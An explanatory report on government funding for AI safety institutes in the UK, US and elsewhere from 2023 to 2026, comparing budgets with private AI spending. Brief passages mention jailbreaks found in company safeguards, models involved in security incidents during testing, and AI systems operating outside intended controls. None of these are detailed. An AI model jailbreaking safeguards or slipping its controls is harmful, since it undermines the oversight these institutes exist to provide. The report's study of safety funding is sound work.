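# Were government funding commitments to AI safety research around the 2023–24 summits adequate?

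## What did governments promise, and did the UK promise the most?

The UK government held the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. South Korea and the UK co-hosted a second in Seoul in May 2024. The Bletchley meeting dealt with the harm that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time, might do, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping human control. Around the time of the two meetings, several governments set up AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced models and do or fund research on their risks.

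The British institute came first, in November 2023. Its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which houses the institute, lists three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing foundational safety research, and passing information between governments, companies and researchers. The institute is not a regulator. It does not certify systems as safe and has no say over whether companies release them, and its work depends on companies agreeing to show it their models.

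Whether governments gave such bodies enough money depends on what the sums are compared with. Other countries' spending shows whether a government did more or less than its peers. An institute's duties show whether it had enough money to do the job its government had set. Company spending on AI shows how fast the technology being tested was growing. An estimate of the risk gives a figure for how much a government should spend even if no other country spends anything.

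An announced sum is a promise that often covers several years, and ministers may announce the same money twice. A yearly budget is what a department plans to spend in one financial year, which in the UK runs from April to March. Actual spending is reported later in the accounts and can differ from both. An announcement of £100 million may therefore mean £100 million in one year, £20 million a year for five years, or a promise that a later government drops.

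Dollar equivalents below use the average exchange rate for the year of the announcement. The 2023 rate is about $1.24 to the pound, calculated from the euro rates in the Federal Reserve's *Foreign Exchange Rates* and Irish Revenue's *Annual average exchange rates* (2025). British sums from 2025 onward use a rate of $1.34, the same as the conversion in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (October 2026).

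### The £100 million

On 24 April 2023, six months before Bletchley, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan announced £100 million ($124 million) in start-up funding for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are AI systems, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that learn from very large data sets and can do many kinds of task. Safety was one of the taskforce's several aims. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, the taskforce would spend the money on "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement". It would build "sovereign" national capabilities, encourage businesses to adopt the technology, and start pilots in public services within six months. About £900 million more for computing power came from a separate budget.

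Seven weeks later, Sunak presented the same £100 million as safety money. He said in the *PM London Tech Week speech* (UK government, 2023) that with this money the UK was "dedicating more funding to AI safety than any other government".

On 18 June the government then appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce, and made safety research before the summit a key focus. In the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, Hogarth said AI safety had until then been "under-resourced". In September the body became the Frontier AI Taskforce. According to Hogarth's first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023), in June DSIT had employed only one researcher with experience of frontier AI, who had paused a PhD to join.

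In November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which took over the safety research and evaluations. DSIT kept what it called the "other core parts" of the taskforce's mission, which were finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening the UK's own AI capabilities. So by the department's own description, only one of three core parts of the taskforce's work was AI safety research in the sense of work to understand, test for, prevent or reduce harm from AI systems.

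It is hard to establish how much of the £100 million went to that part, because neither the April announcement nor the November paper divided the sum by year or purpose. The Frontier AI Taskforce also had no accounts of its own. It explained that its spending would go into DSIT's annual accounts, under the same Treasury controls as the rest of the department. That is normal for a unit inside a ministry, but it means an outsider can't match the announced sum to a line of expenditure.

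### "More than any other country"

The UK government kept claiming to lead the world in AI safety funding. In the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (UK government, 2023), given on 26 October, a week before the summit, Sunak said that the government had "already invested £100m in a new taskforce" and that this was more than any other country had put into AI safety. The institute's founding paper gives the fullest version of the claim, stating that with the initial £100 million, the UK was "providing more funding for AI safety than any other country in the world".

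The £100 million had been allocated rather than "already invested". A ministerial answer republished on the website Parallel Parliament put the Frontier AI Taskforce at 14 researchers, and a team of that size, a few months old, could have spent only a small part of the money on research.

Donelan used the claim to defend the government's policy on AI legislation. On 13 December 2023 Greg Clark, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked whether the government would bring in an AI bill. Donelan said no and added, "What we are doing is investing more than any other nation in AI safety." The committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) records Donelan making the point twice more, once to rebut the idea "that legislation is the only answer". The only rival Donelan compared in any detail was the EU's AI Office, and that comparison was about readiness. Officials in Brussels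 had told Donelan that their office would not be fully working for two to three years.

None of these statements included a figure for any other country. DSIT also defined AI safety broadly, as the "understanding, prevention, and mitigation of harms from AI", including social and economic harms. Under this definition, a fair comparison would have to count every science agency's grants on biased algorithms, unreliable software and disinformation, and the government published no such count. One can, however, compare the money that governments attached to dedicated institutes.

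| Body | Announced money | Period | Yearly average | Nature of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK taskforce and institute (2023) | £100m ($124m) | Not stated | $62m if over two years | Start-up funding; only partly for safety |
| EU AI Office (2024) | €46.5m ($50m), as reported | Set-up phase | Not stated | From existing EU funds; the office is mainly a regulator |
| US institute (2024) | $10m | One year | $10m | For the institute |
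| Canada (2024) | C$50m ($36m) | Five years | $7m | New; for a safety institute |
| Singapore (2022) | S$50m (about $36m) | From 2022 | $7m if over five years | Older grant to a research centre that later became the institute |

The Canadian sum comes from the federal budget of April 2024, seven months before the institute opened. Singapore's dates from before the summits. The government endowed a Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University in 2022 and gave it the additional role of AI safety institute in May 2024. Japan opened its institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, and South Korea opened one in November 2024 inside ETRI, a state electronics research institute. These two countries do not fit the table because neither government led with a headline sum as Britain did, and the cost of a body that borrows staff and offices from its host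 is hard to isolate.

Every institute in the table except the British one got its money or its role after Sunak first made the claim, so the UK had almost no one to compare itself with at the time. Still, the ranking is fairly robust. If only a third of the £100 million went to safety, in line with the three core parts of the mission, and the taskforce spread it over two years, the British figure would be about $21 million a year. That is twice the American figure and roughly three times the Canadian. Only the EU office comes close on this pessimistic reading, and much of its work is enforcing a law, which the British institute does not do.

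The UK very probably promised its institute more money than any other government promised a comparable body. Ministers made a broader claim about all funding for AI safety, which remains unproven and counted money for public-service procurement as safety spending. Their claim also doesn't adjust for the size of each country's AI industry, which would change the comparison, particularly for the United States.

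### The promise for the decade

The founding paper contained a second commitment, which got less attention but mattered more. The government would continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding "as an annual amount for the rest of this decade", provided the institute showed a "continued requirement for that level of public funds". The paper did not give a figure for the 2024–25 funding. The promise was worth £50 million a year if the £100 million was split equally between two financial years, and more if most of it fell in the second.

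The Labour government elected in July 2024 kept the institute, and in February 2025 its Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that it would be renamed the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the Commons committee, Kyle (2025) explained that the name better matched the institute's focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The 2023 paper had also listed biased outputs, discrimination and effects on democracy among the institute's testing priorities. The institute's 2025 budget therefore funded a somewhat different mix of work than its 2023 budget.

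The money came through in the Spending Review of June 2025, in which the Treasury set departmental budgets for several years. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported £240 million for the institute, out of £2 billion for the government's AI plan as a whole. The same plan had up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to support British AI companies. In October DSIT (2025) published the yearly figures:

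| Financial year | Planned budget |
|---|---|
| 2025–26 | £66m ($88m) |
| 2026–27 | £60m ($80m) |
| 2027–28 | £60m |
| 2028–29 | £60m |
| 2029–30 | £60m |

The last four years add up to the £240 million of the Spending Review, so this was the same money set out in more detail. Against a baseline of £50 million a year, the new government had more than kept its predecessor's promise. But the budget still fell from its current level, by 9 per cent in the first year, and then stayed flat in cash terms. If inflation ran at the Bank of England's 2 per cent target, £60 million in 2029–30 would buy what about £55 million bought in 2025–26, a real cut of 16 per cent from the 2025–26 budget.

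DSIT stated in a footnote that the money was "to maintain current operations". Over the same period, the budget of ARIA, an agency that funds high-risk research, was to rise from £184 million to £400 million, and DSIT's research budget as a whole was to grow faster than inflation. The institute's £240 million is about 0.4 per cent of that whole. A flat budget is reasonable for a testing body if the number and difficulty of the things it tests also stay flat, but nobody in government was forecasting that for frontier AI. However, DSIT called the figures a guide and kept the right to shift money between years and programmes.

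The plan stood for a year, until the Treasury announced an "additional £120 million investment" ($161 million) in the institute on 24 October 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic models had been involved in security incidents during testing. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not specify which years the money covers. Spread over all four years of the existing plan, the money would raise the yearly budget from £60 million to £90 million. Spread over the three years from April 2027, it would raise the budget to £100 million a year, the same amount the taskforce had received in total.

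Chancellor John Healey confirmed the money in the Budget four days later. Koopman (2026) reported in *Budget 2026* that it was part of a package of more than £700 million "for AI safety and British tech firms", a phrase that could cause the same confusion as the one in 2023. Some of the package is plainly safety work, including £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which is meant to detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. Other parts use AI to protect something else: £70 million for a centre that looks for weaknesses in critical infrastructure, £60 million for a national cyber shield, and £100 million for a laboratory to detect biological threats. Another £60 million goes to a fund that invests in British AI companies. If only the institute and the new unit are counted, the increase for AI safety is £160 million.

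### What the UK money bought

The clearest return is the department's growth from one frontier AI researcher in June 2023 to more than 100 technical staff by the time of its 2025–26 accounts. In those accounts, DSIT (2026) called the institute the world's leading government capability of its kind. A department's praise for its own unit is weak evidence, but the increase in staff is real. Hogarth set out in 2023 to hire people whom the AI companies also wanted, and the institute's leadership now includes former senior staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

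Adam Beaumont, the institute's director, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (2025) that those staff had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of that year. He also listed results that outsiders can check or use. Working with OpenAI and Anthropic, the institute attacked the companies' safeguards against biological misuse and found dozens of weaknesses, including new "universal jailbreaks", which get round a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. A study in *Science*, with over 76,000 participants, measured how AI persuades people. The institute also gives away its testing software, Inspect, which other governments, companies and academics use. These results show that the budget produced a working laboratory, though not how much risk its work removed. The companies had a reason to cooperate with the institute because it found faults they could fix.

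The institute also makes fairly small grants. Its first scheme, Systemic Safety Grants, offered up to £200,000 per project, minister Feryal Clark told Parliament (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). In March 2025, the UK government announced a £5 million Challenge Fund for outside researchers. The largest scheme, the Alignment Project, funds research on making AI systems act as people intend. It had over £27 million for about 60 projects when the UK government published *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That total includes £5.6 million from OpenAI, about a fifth, and contributions from Microsoft and others, so it isn't all public money.

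Training and testing AI models takes a great deal of computing power, and the AI Security Institute reports priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities in addition to its budget of £66 million a year. The two figures can't be added together, because the institute shares those facilities with other researchers. But its £66 million pays for more research than it would if the institute had to rent all its computing power at market prices, so the British budget is somewhat larger in practice than it looks beside those of institutes without such access.

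DSIT spent £27.7 million ($34 million) on the two-day Bletchley summit in the 2023–24 financial year, according to its *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. That was more than a quarter of the sum on which ministers had based their claim to lead the world, and about as much as the Alignment Project later had for all of its 60 research projects.

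## Was the US institute given enough money for its duties?

The US institute had far less money than the British one and more duties. President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, and in November the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute. The department placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose scientists develop ways to measure things such as radiation doses and the security of encryption, and help write technical standards for industry.

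Much of what Biden asked of NIST was due within nine months. Kraprayoon, Anderson-Samways and colleagues, in *Highlights for Responsible AI from the Biden Administration's FY2025 Budget Proposal*, set out the duties under the order and the budget that followed it. NIST and the institute had to:

- write guidelines, benchmarks and tools for finding dangerous capabilities in AI models and reducing the danger
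- test models, including by red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults
- give regulators technical guidance on authenticating human-made content, watermarking AI-generated content, discrimination by algorithms, transparency and privacy
- plan how the United States would promote technical standards for AI abroad
- help to build a workforce for safe AI

The US institute had to give regulators guidance on watermarks and discrimination, which the British institute did not. NIST had other AI staff who could share the work, so the US institute's own budget understates what the government spent on these duties.

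### "Up to" $10 million

Early in 2024, four senators, two from each party, wrote to the Senate's appropriators to support initial funding for the institute. On 7 March, they welcomed $10 million in the spending bill for fiscal 2024 (October 2023 to September 2024) in Senator Todd Young's *Young, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). NIST planned to hire experts in red-teaming and in measuring what models can do, help set up a joint research centre, and support a consortium of outside organisations.

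The terms were weaker than the senators' statement suggested. Public Knowledge (2025), an advocacy group, and its co-signatories explained in a letter to Congress that NIST "may use up to $10 million annually" on the institute. NIST could therefore have spent nothing on the institute and still complied with Congress's terms. The money would also have come from NIST's general research account, so any spending on the institute would have left less for the agency's other science.

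Funding for that science was already falling. The letter put NIST's cut in 2024 at over 10 per cent. That is right for the agency's total budget but overstates the loss to its own work, because the total includes outside projects that members of Congress pick. According to NIST's *FY 2025* budget summary, the total fell from $1,627 million to $1,460 million. Funding for NIST's own research fell by 4 per cent, from $890.5 million to $857.2 million, while the budget for safety, maintenance and major repairs fell by about a third, to $87.8 million.

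Biden asked for much more within days. His budget for fiscal 2025, published on 11 March 2024, included $65 million for the Commerce Department to "safeguard, regulate, and promote AI", and $47.7 million in additional AI money for NIST. The two sums almost certainly overlap, since NIST belongs to the department and Biden tied both to the same executive order. The remaining $17.3 million may have been existing NIST funding or money for other parts of the department; neither budget summary breaks it down. NIST planned to spend the $47.7 million on AI research, testing infrastructure, technical guidance and help for organisations that measure AI risks, and the institute was only one part of that programme.

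Congress never granted the request. In March 2025 it passed a full-year continuing resolution instead of an ordinary budget, which kept most accounts in the relevant bill at their 2024 level, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. The institute's ceiling therefore stayed at $10 million. In 2024 the Technology Modernization Fund, which mostly pays for replacing old government computer systems, also awarded NIST $10 million for the institute's work, but a single award could not support permanent staff for long.

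### The argument over funding

Supporters of a larger budget based their case mainly on the institute's duties. Kraprayoon and colleagues wrote that the United States was falling behind its allies in government expertise on testing AI, and pointed to the well-known researchers the British institute had hired. They also noted that Britain had put in more than ten times as much money as the United States, although its yearly average was only two to six times as high.

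In May 2025 the signatories of the Public Knowledge letter asked House appropriators for $47.7 million, the amount Biden had requested. They included universities, civil-society groups of differing politics, and Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the institute tests. It is unusual for a company to seek more funding for an agency that tests its products, but Anthropic also had a commercial interest in official tests and standards that customers would trust.

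The letter also raised the state of NIST's buildings. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine estimated that about 63 per cent of the agency's research facilities failed federal standards for acceptable condition, and found that the decay was delaying work and damaging costly equipment. This is a strong argument for a larger NIST budget but a weaker one for a larger institute budget, because AI testing depends less on sound buildings than work such as radiation measurement does. It mostly needs skilled people and computing power, and the government can rent the computing power elsewhere.

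Some early doubts in Congress were about the quality of the science. In December 2023 the leaders of the House Science Committee, from both parties, wrote to NIST about the institute's plans to fund outside research. They complained that AI safety findings were often self-referential and had not faced enough expert criticism, and they wanted NIST to choose recipients openly and on merit. Their complaint had some force, because the field was young and much of its work appeared without formal review. But it was about how to spend the money, and a government laboratory that developed better tests would have been one remedy for weak science.

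The Trump administration objected to the institute's purpose. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and in June his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and said the centre's standards would no longer limit innovators. The institute never had the power to regulate, but Biden's budget described its guidance as material for regulators considering new rules, so the worry that voluntary standards might become compulsory had a basis.

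Revoking the order removed some of the institute's duties and some of the case for more money. It also showed how weak the institute's legal position was, since the Commerce Department had created it without legislation and a new secretary could rename it, narrow its work or close it. To change that, Senators Young and Cantwell introduced the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) in February. The bill would write the centre into law within NIST, according to *Tech bills of the week*.

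### Federal safety grants outside the institute

Other federal agencies also funded AI safety research in these years. The clearest example is the National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, which offered about $20 million over 2023 and 2024 for work on making machine-learning systems behave safely. Part of that money came from Open Philanthropy, a private funder. Nearly all of the programme's funding counts as safety research, so it was worth up to $10 million a year, with the federal share somewhat lower.

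The National AI Research Institutes, a network of university centres led by the NSF, had much more money than the US institute but did much less safety work. Federal agencies put an estimated $118.5 million into them in 2023 and $69 million in 2024, with $72.3 million projected for 2025, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Appendix B* (2024). Most of the 25 institutes apply AI to other problems, such as adult education, farm labour, forestry or the care of older people. One at the University of California, Santa Barbara, uses AI agents to defend computer networks rather than working to protect people from AI. The institute led by the University of Washington comes closer to AI safety, with research on safe learning and control in complex systems, as does the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society, launched in 2023.

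If two or three of the 25 institutes count as safety research and each received an average share, the network spent roughly $6 million to $14 million a year on safety research. The law behind the programme requires the institutes to address the safety and security implications of AI, so some safety research also takes place at institutes that focus mainly on other subjects.

Work funded by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, is harder to classify. Its programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception developed defences against inputs designed to fool AI systems. This is safety research under a broad definition, but the programme was meant to make military equipment dependable and began years before the summits.

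Counting the NSF programme and the university institutes, but not DARPA, would bring the American total to perhaps $25 million to $35 million a year, around three times the institute's budget. That makes the United States look less negligent as a funder of research, but it doesn't show that the country outspent Britain, because a fair comparison would also count British research grants. The extra research money also hardly helps with the duties in Biden's order. A professor with an NSF grant may invent a better test, but does not examine a company's unreleased model for the government or write NIST's guidance.

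### Three years at the same ceiling

For fiscal 2026 the Trump administration proposed cutting NIST's overall budget by $325 million. MeriTalk reported that the administration justified the cut by saying NIST had funded teaching materials that "advance a radical climate agenda", a reason unrelated to AI testing. Congress rejected the cut. The Senate Appropriations Committee put NIST's total in the final bill at $1.847 billion, about a quarter more than in 2024, although some of that was again for outside projects. Trump signed the bill on 23 January 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026).

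The statement accompanying the bill, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, directed "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement science and "up to" $10 million to work done through CAISI. Congress guaranteed a minimum for NIST's general AI research but kept the institute under the same maximum as in 2024. NIST's budget was growing by hundreds of millions of dollars, so a shortage of money can't explain the difference.

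The next attempt came in the House, where the Science Committee unanimously approved a bill on 25 June 2026. The bill, by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2032. An authorisation permits a programme and sets a spending level, but Congress would have to appropriate the money separately before the centre received any.

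Obernolte himself called the $20 million "insufficient", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, arguing that the centre would have too many responsibilities for the smaller sum. He offered another to lift a cap on how many technical experts it could hire, but then withdrew both. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but did not want the funding level to "undermine future progress on the bill". Obernolte conceded that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed.

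Think tanks have proposed larger budgets for the centre. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommended a staff of 184 and at least $84 million a year, which it called a minimum in a 2026 report on the risks of AI systems that do AI research. The America First Policy Institute, which is close to Trump, recommended $50 million to $100 million. Both organisations want a stronger centre, and IFP would give it new jobs, such as placing staff inside AI companies and paying for some of the companies' safety work. Still, these groups have quite different politics, and both they and the Republican who sponsored the House bill arrived at five to ten times the actual budget.

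IFP's figures imply a cost of about $457,000 per staff member, including computing and other expenses. At that rate, $10 million would support about 22 people, whereas the British institute has more than 100 technical staff. The US institute could hire more people by spending less on computing, but it would then have more trouble testing the largest models.

| Fiscal year | Main proposal for more or less money | Institute's ceiling |
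|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Senators asked for initial funding | $10m |
| 2025 | Biden requested $47.7m more for NIST's AI work | $10m |
| 2026 | Trump proposed cutting NIST by $325m | $10m |
| 2027 | House bill would authorise $20m | Not settled by early December 2026 |

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its fiscal 2027 bill on 12 November. The committee Republicans' summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and includes AI among the fields the money should support, but it gives no separate figure for the institute. The House bill provides $725 million for NIST's own research, 15 per cent less than in 2024 before adjusting for inflation, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats. Under that bill, a larger share for the institute would have to come from a smaller account. The government is running on a stopgap law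 that expires on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

### What money could have fixed

By November 2026 the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump's preferred term for AI. Garance Burke of the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that it still received $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. It had lost staff and had no permanent leader. The government had hired and fired one director within days in April, the next had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. The centre had also stopped publishing its research on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

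More money would have dealt with some of this by paying for more testers and computing power, and it might have kept some of the people who left. OpenAI and others asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. But a larger budget would not have stopped the government from dismissing a director within days, and publishing a finished test report costs very little.

It also would not have settled whom the centre answers to. Two former officials told Burke that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that political appointees might soften or suppress findings that embarrassed the AI industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. IFP also wants the centre to have a direct line to a senior official in the White House or cabinet, and considers its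 autonomy more important than its size. Access and autonomy can conflict, since an official who listens to the centre can also pressure it.

The centre is also limited by its access to models. Under Biden, companies agreed voluntarily to share details of their models with the institute, and in September 2026 Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" without explaining how the government would check it. Burke compared this with car safety, where federal researchers crash the cars themselves, publish the results and set national standards. Congress could fund a much larger AI laboratory through an ordinary spending bill, but it would need a different kind of law to let that laboratory test a model against the company's wishes.

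## How did public safety funding compare with private spending on AI?

Advocates of larger public budgets often quoted the gap between public safety funding and company spending on AI as a ratio. The ratio depends largely on what one counts. The figure for safety funding can be an institute's budget alone, all government grants for AI safety research, or all safety money, including charitable grants and the companies' own safety teams. The figure for private spending is usually private AI investment, meaning venture capital and similar funding of AI companies, but it can also be companies' research budgets or spending on data centres.

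Private AI investment in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024, according to *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS. That was about 10,900 times the most the US institute could spend in a year, $10 million. Adding the National Science Foundation's safety programme and the few university institutes that work on safety raises the public total to between $25 million and $35 million. Private investment was about 3,100 to 4,400 times that total.

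The gap is even wider when public funding is compared with capital spending. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together reported well over $200 billion in capital spending for 2024, much of it for data centres. That is more than 20,000 times the institute's funding ceiling and about 6,700 times a public total of $30 million.

AI research budgets would be the closest comparison, but companies don't publish them separately. Alphabet reported spending about $49 billion on research and development in 2024, or 4,900 times the institute's ceiling, but that total includes work on search, phones and self-driving cars.

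### Institute budgets and national AI industries

*The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (September 2024), by the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, compared institute budgets with the size of each country's AI industry. It took the budgets from the International Center for Future Generations, a think tank, and private investment figures from Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly collection of AI statistics. It found that the United States had announced less money in total than the UK, the EU, Canada or Singapore. Per year, the American budget was "middling at best", because Canada and Singapore were spreading their money over several years.

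The EU's place in the yearly ranking depends on how long its office's initial budget was meant to last. The EU had not given a period, so the Center for AI Policy assumed five years. If the total was the reported €46.5 million ($50 million), that makes $10 million a year, the same as the US ceiling. Over two years, it would be $25 million a year.

The comparison with private investment matters more to the group's argument, and it is easy to redo for Britain and the United States using the AI Index figures for 2023 and 2024. The British figure below is the taskforce's £100 million spread over two years.

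| Country and year | Institute money per year | Private AI investment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2023 | $62m | $3.8bn | 1 to 61 |
| UK, 2024 | $62m | $4.5bn | 1 to 73 |
| US, 2023 | $10m (first approved for fiscal 2024) | $67.2bn | 1 to 6,700 |
| US, 2024 | $10m | $109.1bn | 1 to 10,900 |

Relative to private AI investment, Britain gave its AI safety institute over 100 times as much funding as the United States gave its own. Even if only a third of Britain's £100 million went to safety, the ratio was still about 40 to 50 times the American one. This supports the Center for AI Policy's main point that American spending on AI safety did not match American spending on AI progress.

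But the table makes Britain's public funding look larger relative to private spending than it was. The private investment figure excludes Google DeepMind, the largest AI laboratory in London, because its money comes from its parent company. The British institute also spends much of its time testing American models, so its resources are better compared with American private investment in AI, which in 2024 was about 1,760 times the institute's $62 million.

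### The 10,000-to-1 ratio

Campaigners often attribute a ratio of 10,000 to 1 to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, but the figure is hard to trace to a published calculation. In *AI*, a talk published in July 2024, Russell (2024) called for a research institute "of truly global scale and funding levels" but gave no ratio. At a United Nations meeting the same year, he described the resources of academia and government as "a drop in the bucket", according to ITU's *AI Governance Day*. Tristan Harris, who campaigns about the harms of technology, credited him with a ratio of 2,000 to 1 in a podcast covered by Shortform's *AI Expert Warns*.

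The 10,000-to-1 ratio may come from comparing $100 billion of private investment with the budget of either the US institute or the National Science Foundation's safety programme, each about $10 million a year. If so, it includes only one American public budget and leaves out the British institute, charities and the companies' own safety teams. The 2,000-to-1 ratio would fit $200 billion of spending on AI and about $100 million of safety spending from all sources. Both ratios could be right for what they include, but anyone who quotes 10,000 to 1 as the gap between all AI spending and all safety spending is probably overstating it several times over.

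### Safety money from all sources

No government or company publishes a total for AI safety research, so estimates have to combine grant records with guesses about company staff. The figures below count only research meant to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, which excludes most work on bias, privacy and disinformation.

| Source of money, 2023 | Estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $46m | Sum of grants in its public database |
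| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $30m | Sum of its published grants |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $4m | About two-thirds of all its grants |
| Safety teams at four AI companies | $32m | Staff numbers multiplied by cost per person |
| US university research | $11m | The National Science Foundation programme, plus $1m for other work |
| UK taskforce | $21m–$62m | A third or all of the £100m, over two years |

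Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, helped fund both the university programme and the Long-Term Future Fund, so the table counts roughly $5 million twice. Without the overlap, the total is about $140 million to $180 million.

The estimate of company spending is the least reliable. It assumes that Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture, a small London firm, employed between 25 and 95 safety researchers in total, and that each cost about twice their salary. Varying these assumptions gives a range of $19 million to $54 million. Doubling salaries probably allows too little for computing power, offices and benefits at companies that train their own models.

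On these figures, American private AI investment in 2023 was 370 to 480 times safety funding from all sources. Globaia's *Artificial Intelligence Observatory*, a website of AI statistics, puts spending on capabilities at $200 to $1,200 for each dollar spent on safety, depending on how one counts.

Estimates of global spending on AI safety in 2024 disagree. In *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), the pseudonymous writer Impatient_Longtermist (2025) put it at "just over $100m" but gave no source. Three charitable funders alone had given about $80 million in 2023, so that figure probably leaves out most government money or most company money.

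The EA Crux Project's wiki page *Safety Research & Resources* estimates total AI safety research funding at $250 million to $400 million for 2024–25, including about $160 million from governments. It lists only about $10 million a year from Open Philanthropy, far below the $46 million in the foundation's own records for 2023. The total is plausible, but mostly because so much of it is unknown. The itemised sums add up to at most $180 million, so the remaining $70 million or more would have to come mainly from company laboratories, whose spending the page lists as undisclosed.

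A rough estimate from staff numbers is consistent with the wiki's range. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, 600 of them on technical research. At $200,000 to $450,000 each, all 1,100 would cost $220 million to $500 million a year.

### The gap in 2025 and 2026

Safety funding kept growing. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, secured more than $30 million in commitments from several funders in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The British institute's budget grew to $80 million by 2026–27. Investors have put about $268 million into safety start-ups, although they expect a return and some of the money will be spent on selling products.

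Company spending grew much faster. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts expected capital spending on AI in the United States to exceed $600 billion in 2026. The US institute's funding was still capped at $10 million, a ratio of 1 to 60,000. Adding the British institute's $80 million brings the ratio to about 1 to 6,700. Even the wiki's total for all sources, which is a year or two older, would give a ratio of 1 to 1,500 at best.

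The gap roughly tripled when measured by capital spending in both years. The increase came entirely from company spending, since the institute's funding ceiling did not change. Comparing the 1 to 60,000 ratio with the 1 to 10,900 ratio for 2024 would overstate the growth as almost sixfold, because the first uses capital spending and the second uses private investment.

The safety workforce has also grown more slowly than spending on the largest models. It grew from about 400 people in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, not quite tripling in three years. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), a paper by prominent AI researchers, estimated that investment in training the most advanced models was tripling every year.

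### Objections to judging by ratio

Much of the companies' money buys computing power, and testing a finished model takes far less of it than training one. A government could therefore test models well on a small fraction of what companies spend to build them. This is a good reason to discount the largest ratios, especially those based on data centres, which also serve paying customers. But even if nine-tenths of the $109 billion went on things that safety work doesn't need, the US institute's ratio would still be about 1 to 1,090.

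Safety research that goes beyond testing can also need a lot of computing power, for example when researchers retrain a large AI model to test whether a new method improves its behaviour. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a choice between taking this computing power from customers and taking it from capabilities research. One policy in the paper's model gives up customer services equal to 11.5 per cent of those available during a period of rapid AI progress, and does most of the safety work early. It comes within one percentage point of the best policy tested that could also cut capabilities research. These results depend on the model's assumptions, but the computing power involved is far beyond what a $10 million institute could buy.

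Investment also pays for more than research. A company that raises $1 billion may spend it over several years on salaries, advertising and customer support, and many AI start-ups build applications on top of other companies' models. Comparing an institute's budget with the cost of training a single model avoids this problem. Globaia puts the cost of training one model at $388 million, which is 39 times the US institute's yearly ceiling and more than four times the British institute's budget for 2025–26. Both gaps are large, though much smaller than 10,000 to 1.

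Some critics of public spending hold that companies should pay to make their own products safe. Russell agrees in part and has urged the private sector to do much more safety research. But companies have weak reasons to fund work whose benefits go largely to others. CSIS makes this argument about research in general and cites interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, as research that helps society but offers any one company little short-term return. The Paris Peace Forum, a French non-profit, and the AI safety centre CeSIA (2026) similarly call trusted evidence on AI-enabled cyber risk a public good. A company's tests of its own model also can't replace an outside check, however much it spends on them.

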